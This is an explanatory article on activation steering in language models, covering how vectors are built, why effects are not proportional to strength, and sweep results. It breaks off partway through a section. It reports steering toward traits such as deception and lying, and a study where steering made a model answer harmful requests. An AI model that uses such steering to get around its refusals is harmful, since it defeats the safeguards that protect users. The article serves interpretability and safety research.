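# Why the effect of a steering vector is not proportional to its strength

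## Adding a vector to a model's activations, and what "linear in strength" would mean

Activation steering is a method for changing how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. The operator adds a vector (a long list of numbers) that corresponds to some trait, such as refusing requests or flattering the user, to the model's internal state partway through the computation. A number called the coefficient sets how much of the vector is added. Doubling the coefficient usually does not double the effect. Behaviour tends to change slowly at first, then quickly, then to level off or reverse, and at high settings the text becomes incoherent. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, note that despite the method's popularity there is little theory of how to choose the coefficient.

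### From tokens to probabilities

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their parts. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token. In GPT-2-XL, an older model used in much early steering work, this vector has 1,600 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them.

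Every token therefore has a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers pass information to one another by adding to it and reading from it. A token's activation at a given layer, h, is the value of its residual stream at that layer.

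A layer, or block, has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward network works on each token separately and passes its numbers through a nonlinear function. In modern models a normalization step comes before each part, hence the name "pre-norm block". Normalization (LayerNorm or the simpler RMSNorm) rescales a vector to a standard size. In symbols:

h′ = h + attention(norm(h))

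h_next = h′ + feedforward(norm(h′))

Normalization changes only the copy of the running total that attention or the feed-forward network reads. The running total itself keeps its size, so anything added to it stays there at full length unless a later layer cancels it.

After the last layer, the model normalizes its activation vector once more and takes the dot product of the result with a stored vector u for each token in its vocabulary. This step, called the unembedding, gives each token a raw score, its logit. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again.

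### Building the vector and adding it

The most common recipe for a steering vector is the difference of means. Researchers collect texts that show a trait and texts that don't, run both sets through the model, record the activations at one layer, average each set and subtract:

v = (mean h with the trait) − (mean h without it)

Taimeskhanov and colleagues, for example, had a model write 500 responses under an instruction to display a trait such as joy or evil. The contrasting set was either 500 responses showing the opposite trait or 500 that the model to be steered produced from an empty prompt. Whatever the two sets share, on average, cancels in the subtraction. Dividing v by its length gives the unit direction s, which points the same way as v but has length 1.

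Steering replaces the activation at the chosen layer with

h + αv

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. Here α is the coefficient. A positive value pushes towards the trait, a negative one pushes away from it, and zero leaves the model alone. For a difference-of-means vector, α = 1 has a concrete meaning: it moves the activation by exactly the gap between the two averages.

The technique took its present form in two papers. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) built a vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" minus "Hate", and called α the "injection coefficient". *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged over many pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differed only in the final answer letter, and called α the multiplier.

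The coefficient on its own is a poor measure of how hard the push is, because it takes no account of how long v is or how long the activation was to begin with. The relative strength does:

ρ = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

where ‖·‖ means length. Suppose v has length 10 and h has length 100. Then α = 2 gives ρ = 0.2, an addition one fifth the size of what was already there. If h has length 400 at another layer, the same vector and the same α give ρ = 0.05. Turner and colleagues report that their coefficients are typically below 15, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues go up to 200 in some experiments, and without the lengths nobody can tell from those figures who pushed harder. A sweep over α at one layer is also a sweep over slightly different values of ρ for different tokens, since their activations differ in length.

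### Why people expected proportional effects

The expectation of a linear effect comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a neural network represents concepts as directions in the space of its activations. In the best-known illustration, which predates the transformer, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen" in some word embeddings. If there is a direction from male to female, it seems natural that a model would also have directions for sentiment, honesty or refusal.

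Even if a model represents a concept as a direction, moving further along that direction need not mean more of the concept. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), calls this further property "Intensity as Scaling", meaning that points further out along the same ray represent the same feature at greater intensity. He pairs it with "Composition as Addition", meaning that several features present at once are represented by the sum of their vectors. The case for proportional steering combines these two properties. Adding αv adds α units of the concept, so doubling α should double the amount added to the model's state, and the effect on the output should double too.

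*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025, against 11 in 2023, and found that a substantial fraction simply assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools, including steering vectors. The evidence it collects is mixed. Many features, such as sentiment and truthfulness, do look like directions, but others do not. Several models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. Even the well-known word-analogy result is less general than it seems, since one set of embeddings that scored 75% on the original kind of test fell below 30% on a larger one. The strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, has clear counterexamples, while the weak version, that some are, is hard to refute but doesn't establish whether the trait an operator wants to steer is one of them.

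Even if adding more of the vector puts more of the concept in the activation, it doesn't follow that the behaviour increases in proportion. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) prove that adding a growing multiple of a concept's vector increases the concept's probability, but not that the increase is proportional. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) requires only that the steered probability be higher than the unsteered one. Both conditions are compatible with an effect that is very small over one range of α and very large over the next. Lee and colleagues also point out that theorems of this kind cover only the last layer, immediately before the unembedding. People mostly steer in the middle layers, where the effects are largest.

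The expectation of proportionality also comes from the architecture. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure", since every layer adds to it. That is right about the sum, but it doesn't make the effect of an added vector linear. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note hosted at Columbia University, works through what happens when someone adds v at one layer. The final activation is still the sum of everything the layers contributed, but every contribution after the steered layer has changed, because those layers now receive a different input and respond to it nonlinearly. One can write the same kind of sum for a network with no residual stream, so the sum alone is not enough to predict the response to v.

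Elhage and colleagues set normalization aside in a footnote, arguing that it is a fixed transformation up to a scaling factor. This simplification is reasonable for analyzing an unmodified model, but under steering the scaling factor depends on α.

### Four quantities that could be linear in α

"Linear" here means that a quantity plotted against α gives a straight line, so equal steps in α change the quantity by equal amounts. The effect, measured as the change from the unsteered model, is then proportional to α. Whether this holds depends on which quantity we plot.

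The activation at the steered layer is linear by construction. It equals h + αv, and its component along s grows by ‖v‖ for each unit of α, whatever the model or the trait. This is arithmetic and needs no experiment. (The length of the activation does not grow in a straight line, and neither does its angle to s, which matters as soon as a normalization step follows.)

The logits are linear in α only if nothing between the steered layer and the unembedding responds nonlinearly to the change. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified model with this property. It multiplies the steered activation directly by the unembedding vectors, so each token's logit is its unsteered value plus α times a constant.

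The log-odds between two outcomes is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For two tokens A and B the softmax total cancels out of the ratio, and the log-odds is just the logit of A minus the logit of B. If v goes in at the very end, with no normalization in the way,

log(P(A)/P(B)) = h·(u_A − u_B) + α v·(u_A − u_B)

which is a straight line in α. The starting point depends on the prompt, through h, and the slope does not. This agrees with another theorem by Park and colleagues: given that the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds between them is a linear function of the last-layer activation. Straight logits always give straight log-odds between two tokens. The reverse does not hold, because a curved change that raises every logit by the same amount leaves all the log-odds where they were.

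People usually care about the probability or judged rate of a behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability on the answer letter that matched the behaviour, and had GPT-4 score free-form answers from 1 to 10. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and had another model label whether the trait was present. Unlike log-odds, these quantities have a floor and a ceiling, so they can't keep changing linearly with α indefinitely.

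An invented example shows how much the two scales can differ. A model must answer a question with A or B, and A shows the trait. Without steering, the log-odds of A against B is −4, and each unit of α adds exactly 2.

| α | Log-odds of A | Probability of A | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | |
| 1 | −2 | 11.9% | 10.1 points |
| 2 | 0 | 50.0% | 38.1 points |
| 3 | 2 | 88.1% | 38.1 points |
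| 4 | 4 | 98.2% | 10.1 points |

The log-odds column is a straight line and the probability column is an S. The curve comes entirely from the change of scale, and nothing in the model has saturated or broken. The total gain in probability at α = 4 is exactly twice the gain at α = 2, so an experimenter who tried only those two values would conclude that the effect is proportional.

Suppose the same model starts at log-odds 0 instead of −4 on a second question. One unit of α again adds 2, but this raises the probability from 50% to 88%, a gain of 38 points compared with 10 on the first question. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this dependence on the starting point as a major limitation of contrastive activation addition. The method does not account for how much of the behaviour the model already shows in a given context, so α alone may not determine what the model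 does.

Real data are less regular than the table. With Llama 2 13B Chat and no system prompt, Panickssery and colleagues found average probabilities for corrigible answers (those that accept correction or modification by humans) of 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83 at coefficients −1, 0 and +1. Converting these to log-odds still gives unequal steps, of about 0.5 and 1.3. This is weak evidence, because there are only three points, each averaged over 50 questions, and the log-odds of an average is not the average of the log-odds. But it suggests that the change of scale may not be the whole explanation.

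For a real transformer, Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered logits as

logits(α) = norm(h + αv + R(α)) · W

where W collects the unembedding vectors and R(α) stands for everything else that reaches the end of the stream, including the later layers' response to the push. Bending can enter through R(α), because attention, the feed-forward networks and the normalization inside each block are all nonlinear. It can enter through the final normalization, which rescales the sum by an amount that depends on α. And it enters once more when softmax turns the logits into probabilities, even if everything before it was straight.

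## What happens to behaviour when the strength is raised step by step

Researchers measure how behaviour changes with strength because the formula for the steered logits does not give the shape of the curve. They run a coefficient sweep, in which they steer a model with the same vector at many coefficients and record what it does at each one. The coefficients in these sweeps run from 1 to 5,000 and cannot be compared between studies, but the shapes of the curves can. Most curves rise at first. Some then level off, some turn back down, and some end where the text stops making sense. Other curves never rise.

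### Rising and levelling off

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steered two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. In one task they tried to make continuations of toxic prompts less toxic, and in the other they tried to push continuations of neutral text towards fear or sadness. The steering directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, each with its own direction. The researchers scored toxicity and emotion with classifiers, and measured text quality by repetition and by perplexity under GPT-2, which is high when GPT-2 predicts the text badly.

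With the vector added at every token, the effect grew with α and then saturated. Perplexity stayed flat at low strength, then rose sharply along with repetition. The working coefficients were set just below the strength where this rise began, at 2 to 2.5 on Llama and 30 to 35 on Gemma.

The experimental set-up probably makes the curve look gentler than it would with plain steering. After adding the vector, it rescales the activation to its original length, caps the activation's component along the steering direction at 40, and penalises repeated words during sampling. In a subset of the Gemma toxicity runs, these measures cut perplexity from about 82 to 30. The cap is close to the coefficients used on Gemma, so it may cause some of the plateau on that model. This is less of a concern on Llama, where the coefficients were far smaller.

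Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, found a similar rise in a very different task. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote one question about a topic, and only the steering determined the type of question (criteria, causes, scope, consequences, implementation, evidence or alternatives). At each coefficient α, another model, Qwen3.6-27B, judged the type of 200 outputs and scored their fluency out of 5. The share of questions of the intended type rose with α for all seven types. It peaked above 0.9 for four of them, at about 0.7 for criteria and causes, and at about 0.6 for scope.

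Fluency fell at large α, and part of the rise occurred where the text was already getting less fluent. For questions about causes, the best share was only 0.44 when fluency had to be at least 4.5. Fluency began to drop at smaller coefficients for causes and evidence than for the other types. Morise suggests, as one possible interpretation, that the unsteered model rarely asks such questions, so steering has to move it further from its usual output. That is plausible, but he did not test it separately. He repeated the task on Gemma 2 9B with coefficients from −180 to 300 in steps of 30. When fluency had to be at least 4.9, the best shares ranged from 0.64 to nearly 1 at one layer and from 0.80 to 1 at a later one.

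### Rising and then falling

Bas and Novak (2025) ran the broadest sweep across behaviours in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They built difference-of-means vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and added them at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question. The behaviours included formatting habits, stock characters (such as a pirate and a vegan advocate), personality traits, misaligned behaviour such as deception, and imitations of famous people.

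Trait expression rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as α increased and approached zero at the top of the range. Coherence averaged 49.3 over all the steered trials, compared with about 88 when a model was prompted, rather than steered, to show the trait. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting habits, kept benefiting from stronger steering.

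The general shape of the curve is probably more reliable than the ranking of behaviours. Bas and Novak report that personality traits are among the behaviours that peak lower and decay earlier in the sweep, but in their comparison with prompting, steering averages 90.8 on personality traits and 67.1 on stock characters, which is hard to reconcile with that ranking. The scoring rule also treated some answers as missing, including those the judge refused to score. This could matter most at high coefficients, where many answers are broken.

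The position of the peak also depended on the number of examples used to build the vector. For the vegan persona, vectors built from few examples peaked at low coefficients, while those built from more examples kept improving as the coefficient rose. Bas and Novak attribute this to the stability of larger samples. They also observe that the difference between the two averages shrinks as examples are added, so the vector gets shorter. Some of the shift in the peak could therefore be due to a lower relative strength at each α.

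*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, on a scale with no ceiling. The researchers gave Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B questions in which the user states an opinion and the model picks one of two answers, and measured the log-odds of the answer that agrees with the user. Without steering, the average was +1.01 on Gemma and +3.00 on Qwen, so both models leaned towards agreement. The researchers then added unit-length vectors for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, which came from an existing library and were not built with sycophancy in mind.

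On Gemma the sweep covered ±500, ±1,000, ±2,000 and ±5,000. The average for the three critical roles had moved clear of the random-vector results by the time the coefficient reached +1,000, and the gap was widest at +2,000. At that setting Skeptic had lowered the log-odds by 0.71, Judge by 0.56 and Devil's Advocate by 0.52. The gap was smaller at +5,000. The limits of a probability scale cannot explain this, because log-odds have no lower limit. The gap also depends on the random vectors, so it could have narrowed because they began to have more effect. On Qwen, where the coefficients were a tenth as large, the curves were steeper and some conditions broke down at ±500. The role Pacifist at +500 kept producing variations on "the truth that is the truth". Kelkar and colleagues leave conditions they flagged as degraded out of their plotted curves, so the plots do not show this breakdown.

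The random vectors show more directly that the effect is not proportional to strength. If the response were linear, reversing a vector would reverse its effect, so ten random vectors that lowered sycophancy on average at +200 would raise it on average at −200. On Qwen they lowered it at both strengths, with an average change in log-odds of −0.76 at +200 and −1.10 at −200. The effect varied widely between vectors, with standard deviations of 0.91 and 0.83, but two negative averages are hard to reconcile with a proportional response. One reading is that any sufficiently large disturbance weakens Qwen's strong initial preference, whatever the disturbance's direction.

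### Rising until the text breaks down

An inverted U can come from a measure that counts only coherent answers. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) report a sweep that shows this. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, subtracted the original model's activations from the copy's, and added the average difference to the original model at layers 0 to 15. They then gave the steered model 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and counted a response only if one judge found it harmful and another scored it above 50 out of 100 for coherence.

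Of the 313 responses at each strength, the number that were both coherent and harmful was 1 (0.3%) at α = 1, 27 (8.6%) at α = 2, 117 (37.4%) at α = 2.5, 40 (12.8%) at α = 3 and 0 at α = 5. Coherence fell sharply at the higher strengths. All 313 responses were coherent at α = 1, but only 63 at α = 3 and 4 at α = 5, and the average coherence score fell from 94 to 26 to 4. Many outputs had degenerated into repeated formatting markers or almost empty text. Of the 63 coherent responses at α = 3, 40 were harmful, so the model had not gone back to refusing.

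Cao and colleagues write that their data do not establish a phase transition (a sudden change of state, like water freezing), although the jump from 8.6% to 37.4% over half a unit of α looks abrupt. The log-odds support their caution. The three rising points are about −5.7, −2.4 and −0.5 in log-odds, so the slope is 3.4 per unit of α over the first interval and 3.7 over the second, which is close to a straight line. However, the first point rests on a single response, and the log-odds of an average can mislead. Five strengths are in any case too few to locate a threshold.

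The rates are also noisy. With the same model, benchmark, coefficient (3) and layers (22 to 25), the paper reports 23.3% in its main comparison and 33.6% in its comparison of layers. A ten-point gap between two strengths would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference, but the fall from 37% to zero is much larger, and the coherence scores fall too.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures both activations and text as honesty and compassion vectors are added at layer 32 of Qwen3.6-27B with increasing coefficients. Under uniform steering, one measure of the shift in the activations grew steadily with the coefficient, reaching about 50 for honesty and about 100 for compassion. Cross-entropy, which is higher when text is harder to predict, rose further at the higher coefficients, and the judge's coherence ratings declined. The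 activations can therefore shift steadily while the quality of the text falls markedly.

### No response, and how much a null result is worth

Some vectors do very little at any strength. Kelkar and colleagues expected agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator to make Gemma more sycophantic. They tested each role across the full sweep and kept the coefficient at which it differed most from random vectors in the expected direction. Even at that coefficient, the log-odds moved by only −0.05, +0.10 and +0.05, no more than random vectors typically produced. The test was less informative on Qwen because the unsteered model already agreed with the user 84% of the time, leaving little room for an increase.

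Bas and Novak report that Tan and colleagues (2024) could not steer many of the behaviours they tested, even after trying a range of layers and strengths.

Finding no effect across a wide range of strengths is fairly good evidence that a vector doesn't control a behaviour. Finding no effect at a single strength is much weaker evidence, because in every curve described so far the vector does almost nothing at low strength, and in several the measured behaviour disappears again at high strength. Cao and colleagues would have found one harmful response in 313 if they had tested only α = 1, and none if they had tested only α = 5.

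The same paper reports null results that are open to this doubt. At α = 3, steering layers 24 and 25 gave one coherent harmful response in 313, and the authors conclude that steering higher layers would not produce the effect. But they tried only one strength, and they compared steering two layers with steering ranges of four and five. In a more careful control, they built a vector from a copy of the model fine-tuned on secure code, and at α = 3 it produced no harmful responses. Because they did not rescale the secure-code and insecure-code vectors to a common length, α = 3 may have been a weaker intervention for one than for the other. All 313 responses under the secure-code vector were coherent, so the steering was still well short of the strength that would break the model. Raising α until responses started to become incoherent would have made this null result more convincing.

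A fixed set of coefficients can be too large in some cases and too small in others. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes sweeps over sparse-autoencoder features in two models. At a late layer of the smaller model, the activations were about 2.5 times as long as they were two layers earlier. The experiment scaled its coefficient grid to that length, which made the coefficients too large, so the text lost coherence and hardly any features counted as steerable. At a late layer of the larger model, most features needed coefficients beyond the top of the grid. In both cases the results would list features as unsteerable when the experiment had not tried them at a suitable strength.

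Trying a range of values for the relative strength ρ reduces the problem. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests ρ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 in three models, but different layers or models may respond at different values.

The coefficient that works can differ between models in sign as well as size. Kelkar and colleagues lowered sycophancy on Gemma by steering towards the roles Scientist and Contrarian with a coefficient of +2,000, but on Qwen the coefficients that worked were −100 and −200, which steer away from those roles.

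### Variation between prompts

Almost every curve so far is an average over prompts, and the prompts do not all respond alike. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied this in Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of two-option questions, each set about one behaviour. For each set, he built a difference-of-means vector from 250 question pairs, added it at layer 13, and measured on 500 other questions how much the logit of the answer matching the behaviour changed relative to that of the other answer. For some questions the change was negative, so the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour it was meant to encourage. Tan and colleagues had reported such "anti-steerable" cases in 2024, and Braun used the fraction of them in each set as his measure of reliability.

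He found that reliability depends on how well the individual question pairs agree. In the most steerable sets, the differences from single pairs pointed in roughly the same direction as their average, which is the steering vector. In the least steerable sets, they were scattered, and some were nearly perpendicular to it. Sets with better agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions where the effect went the wrong way. This is a correlation across 36 sets in one model, but it makes sense, because an average of directions that disagree may not be the right direction for many of the questions.

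A behaviour can look weakly steerable when prompts respond strongly but in opposite directions. If the log-odds rise by 2 on 70 prompts and fall by 2 on the other 30, the average change is +0.8, although no prompt changed by that amount. The usual summary statistic, the "steerability score", loses more detail. To rank the 36 behaviours, Braun followed Tan and colleagues in averaging the logit difference over prompts at each of seven coefficients between −1.5 and 1.5, fitting a straight line through the averages, and using its slope as the score. This is a reasonable way to rank behaviours, but a curve that stays flat and then jumps can have the same score as one that climbs evenly.

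Averaging over prompts can also make sudden changes look gradual. For example, ten prompts might each switch from never showing a trait to always showing it at a single strength. If one prompt switches at α = 1, two at 1.5, four at 2, two at 2.5 and one at 3, the average rates at those strengths are 10%, 30%, 70%, 90% and 100%, which form a smooth S-shaped curve. Ten prompts that all became more likely to show the trait in the same gradual way could produce the same averages.

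An experimenter has to sample each prompt many times at one strength to tell these cases apart. At α = 2, seven of the switching prompts would show the trait every time and three never would, while each of the gradual prompts would show it in about 70% of samples. Taimeskhanov and colleagues drew 32 completions per prompt, which would allow this check. Cao and colleagues scored one response per request at each strength, so their sweep cannot distinguish prompts that switch sharply from prompts that change gradually.

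Some published results suggest sharp switching. In one example from Eshraghi and colleagues, the fear classifier's score rises from 0.018 without steering to 0.98 with it. On Gemma, the average gain for fear was only 0.25 even when 90% of tokens were steered, so some outputs may have switched completely while others barely moved. This evidence is weak because authors choose which examples to print, and classifiers of this kind tend to give scores near 0 or 1.

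Kelkar and colleagues have a clearer case of an average hiding differences between prompts. On Qwen, the Skeptic and Judge vectors lowered the average log-odds of the agreeing answer by similar amounts, 1.82 and 1.70. But Skeptic cut the share of questions on which the model preferred that answer by 18.1 percentage points, while Judge cut it by only 4.4. The share changes only when a question's log-odds cross zero, so Judge must have shifted the log-odds on many questions without changing which answer the model preferred.

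### Steering only some of the tokens

The coefficient α sets how far each activation moves, but the operator also decides how many activations to move. Most methods add the vector at every token. Eshraghi and colleagues instead added it at each token with probability p. They varied p and kept α at the value they had chosen for steering every token. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B.

| p | Share of tokens actually steered | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in fear probability |
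|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 0.7 | 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

The effect isn't proportional to the share of tokens steered either. It is more than proportional for toxicity and less than proportional for fear. Steering about half the tokens gives 90% of the toxicity reduction at the bottom of the table but only 43% of the gain in fear. On Llama 3.1 8B, p = 0.5 kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction from full steering, but on the emotion tasks it took p = 0.7 to keep over 75% of the effect. On Gemma with the toxicity task, perplexity and repetition both rose with p, so steering fewer tokens did less harm to fluency.

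The coefficient α and the share of tokens steered, p, can partly substitute for each other. When Eshraghi and colleagues searched for the best α at each p on the fear task, it tended to rise as p fell. Raising p moves more activations and raising α moves each of them further, so a report that gives α but not p leaves out part of the strength. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues steered the prompt and the first three generated tokens, while Kelkar and colleagues steered every position.

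The effect also depends on which tokens are steered. In a variant of the coin-flip method, Eshraghi and colleagues flipped one coin per text and, on heads, steered only the first 32 tokens. At p = 0.9, this lowered toxicity by 0.230 on average. Since a tenth of the texts received no steering, the reduction in a steered text was about 0.26, roughly what the token-by-token method achieved by steering 87% of all tokens. For fear, the same calculation gives about 0.08, compared with 0.25 for the token-by-token method. Toxicity in these continuations seems to depend mainly on how the text begins, while fear needs continued steering.

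Morise fed Llama a prepared text one token at a time, added the steering vector at a single step, and compared the model's internal features with those of the target type of question. The shift was visible through the later layers at that step, but little of it seemed to carry over to the next one. He concludes that a lasting effect requires repeated steering. His test measured internal features and held the text fixed in its main condition, so it is weaker evidence about cases like toxicity, where an early change of wording can alter everything that follows.

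Other methods change the coefficient during generation. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes schedules that hold α constant for the first k positions and then set it to zero, reduce it linearly to zero, or decay it exponentially. It also describes rules that choose the strength at each token, for example by steering weakly when a trial push changes the next-token distribution only a little. Under any of these schedules, a single α no longer describes the strength, so a sweep has to vary the schedule as well as the coefficient.

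## How softmax and sampling bend a straight-line change in the logits

Softmax and sampling bend the response to α without anything going wrong inside the model, so some of these curves would appear even if steering changed every logit linearly. Softmax makes the probabilities of all tokens sum to one, so a token can become less likely even as its logit rises, if the logits of other tokens rise faster. Sampling then produces a text of many tokens, and researchers mostly judge the text.

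### Three tokens with straight logits

Suppose a vector for joy steers a model that is about to complete the sentence "Today I feel", and only three words can follow. The logit of "okay" is 5 at every strength, the logit of "happy" is 3 + α, and the logit of "ecstatic" is 2α. Softmax gives these probabilities:

| α | "ecstatic" (2α) | "happy" (3 + α) | "okay" (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 11.8% | 87.6% |
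| 2 | 15.5% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| 2.5 | 27.4% | 45.2% | 27.4% |
| 3 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% |

As α increases, the probability of "ecstatic" rises throughout while that of "okay" falls. The probability of "happy" climbs from 12% to 45% at α = 2.5, then falls back to 12% at α = 5, although its logit rises by exactly 1 per unit of α. A researcher who counted only "happy" would plot an inverted U and might conclude that strong steering had damaged the model.

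The general rule follows from differentiating the softmax formula. Write p for a token's probability and M for the slope of its logit, meaning how much the logit gains per unit of α. Then

rate of change of p = p × (M − M̄)

where M̄ is the mean slope of all the tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token's probability rises while its slope exceeds M̄ and falls once M̄ has overtaken it. At α = 0 "okay" holds most of the probability, so M̄ is only 0.13 and "happy", with a slope of 1, gains. M̄ reaches 1 at α = 2.5, which is where "happy" peaks. By α = 5 it is 1.87, and only "ecstatic" is still above it.

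The mean slope M̄ never decreases as α increases, because steering shifts probability towards tokens with larger slopes. Its rate of change is the variance of the slopes, which is never negative. So if the logits change linearly with α, a token's probability has at most one peak. If a token's probability falls and then rises again as α increases, softmax alone cannot be the cause.

The position and height of the peak depend on the prompt. If "okay" started at a logit of 9 under a different prompt, with the vector, the slopes and the other starting logits unchanged, "happy" would peak at α = 4.5 instead of 2.5, and its highest probability would be 10% instead of 45%.

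The log-odds between any two of these tokens still change linearly with α. For "happy" against "okay", they equal α − 2 in every row of the table. They keep rising even where "happy" is losing probability, because "okay" is losing it proportionally faster.

### The theory for a whole vocabulary

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove results of this kind for a vocabulary of any size. They use the unconstrained features model, a simplified model in which every logit is a straight-line function of α. It gives each context its own vector of freely trained numbers and has no attention, feed-forward networks or normalization. The rationale is that a large transformer is flexible enough to produce almost any vector for a context, so a theorist can leave out the layers that produce it.

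The theory also makes strong assumptions about the training data. The vocabulary splits into equal groups that do not overlap, one per concept, and each context contains tokens from a single group. A token's probability of coming next depends only on whether it belongs to the context's group, and is higher if it does. The theory also assumes that the model has learned these probabilities exactly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues illustrate this with nine letters split into lowercase, uppercase and Greek groups. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words.

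Under these assumptions, the training data determine each token's slope. For a difference-of-means vector, a token's slope M is its average log-probability in the contexts that show the trait minus its average in the contexts that do not. Steering multiplies the token's unsteered probability by exp(αM) and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one, as with the three words above. Tokens of the target concept always have a positive slope, and all other tokens have a slope of zero or below.

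According to Theorem 3.3, each token's probability has a single peak in α, except that tokens with the largest slope rise throughout and those with the smallest fall throughout. Off-target tokens (those outside the target concept) always peak at a lower strength than target tokens, because M̄ passes their smaller slopes first as α increases. Taimeskhanov and colleagues take this to suggest a "sweet spot", a range of α in which off-target tokens are already fading while the probability is still spread over many target tokens. They also suggest adapting α to the prompt, because the peaks move with the context, as in the example.

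At very large α, the tokens with the largest slope take all the probability and share it in proportion to their unsteered probabilities. (A real transformer ends differently, because its final normalization stops the logits from growing without limit.)

Theorem 3.6 is about the total probability of a concept's tokens. In an invented example with the nine letters, suppose the letters from the context's own group have a total probability of 90%, and those from each other group have 5%. The context is uppercase, and the steering vector is the average activation for lowercase contexts minus the average for uppercase ones.

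| α | Lowercase (target) | Uppercase | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 44.7% | 44.7% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 0.02% | 0.3% |

At α = 1 the probabilities are exactly those of a lowercase context, because the vector is the difference between the two kinds of context. The vector was built without Greek letters, yet their probability doubles and then falls as α increases. It rises at first because the probability of the uppercase letters is falling so quickly.

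According to the theorem, the target concept's probability rises throughout, a concept whose slopes all lie below every other concept's falls throughout, and a concept with neither the largest nor the smallest slopes tends to a limit. The paper is inconsistent about this limit. The text after the theorem says that such a concept returns to its unsteered probability. In the theorem's formula, however, the change in probability tends to minus the unsteered probability, so the probability itself tends to zero, and the proof in the appendix gives the same result. The Greek letters, for example, pass through their unsteered 5% at α = 1 but continue towards zero.

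The theorem also gives a formula for the curve. In terms of a concept's total probability P, it amounts to

P(α) = σ(r + ν(α))

where σ is the logistic function, the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into a probability. Here r is the concept's unsteered log-odds against all other tokens together, and ν(α) is the change that steering makes to them. The paper writes this with tanh, which is the same S on a different scale.

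Any probability is the logistic function of its own log-odds, so writing the curve this way does not make it a clean S. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the slope of ν is the mean M inside the concept minus the mean M outside it. For the target concept, this slope is always positive and never exceeds the gap between the largest and smallest logit slopes. The target's probability therefore keeps rising towards 1, but its log-odds need not rise in a straight line. In the letters example, the lowercase log-odds rise by 5.6 per unit of α at the start and by only 2.9 at high strength. This is because uppercase letters lose probability fastest, and once their probability is negligible, the remaining competitors are Greek letters, whose logits do not fall.

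Unlike the log-odds between two fixed tokens, then, the log-odds between a concept and everything else can bend even when every logit is straight.

The total probability of a concept's words can also keep rising while the text gets worse. In the three-word example, the combined probability of the joyful words "happy" and "ecstatic" rises from 12% at α = 0 to 99% at α = 5, where nearly all of it is on one word.

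### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven transformers, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. The others were three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, two smaller Qwen 3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They used steering vectors for twelve concepts, some character traits (evil, joy, lying) and some topics (math, medicine, coding).

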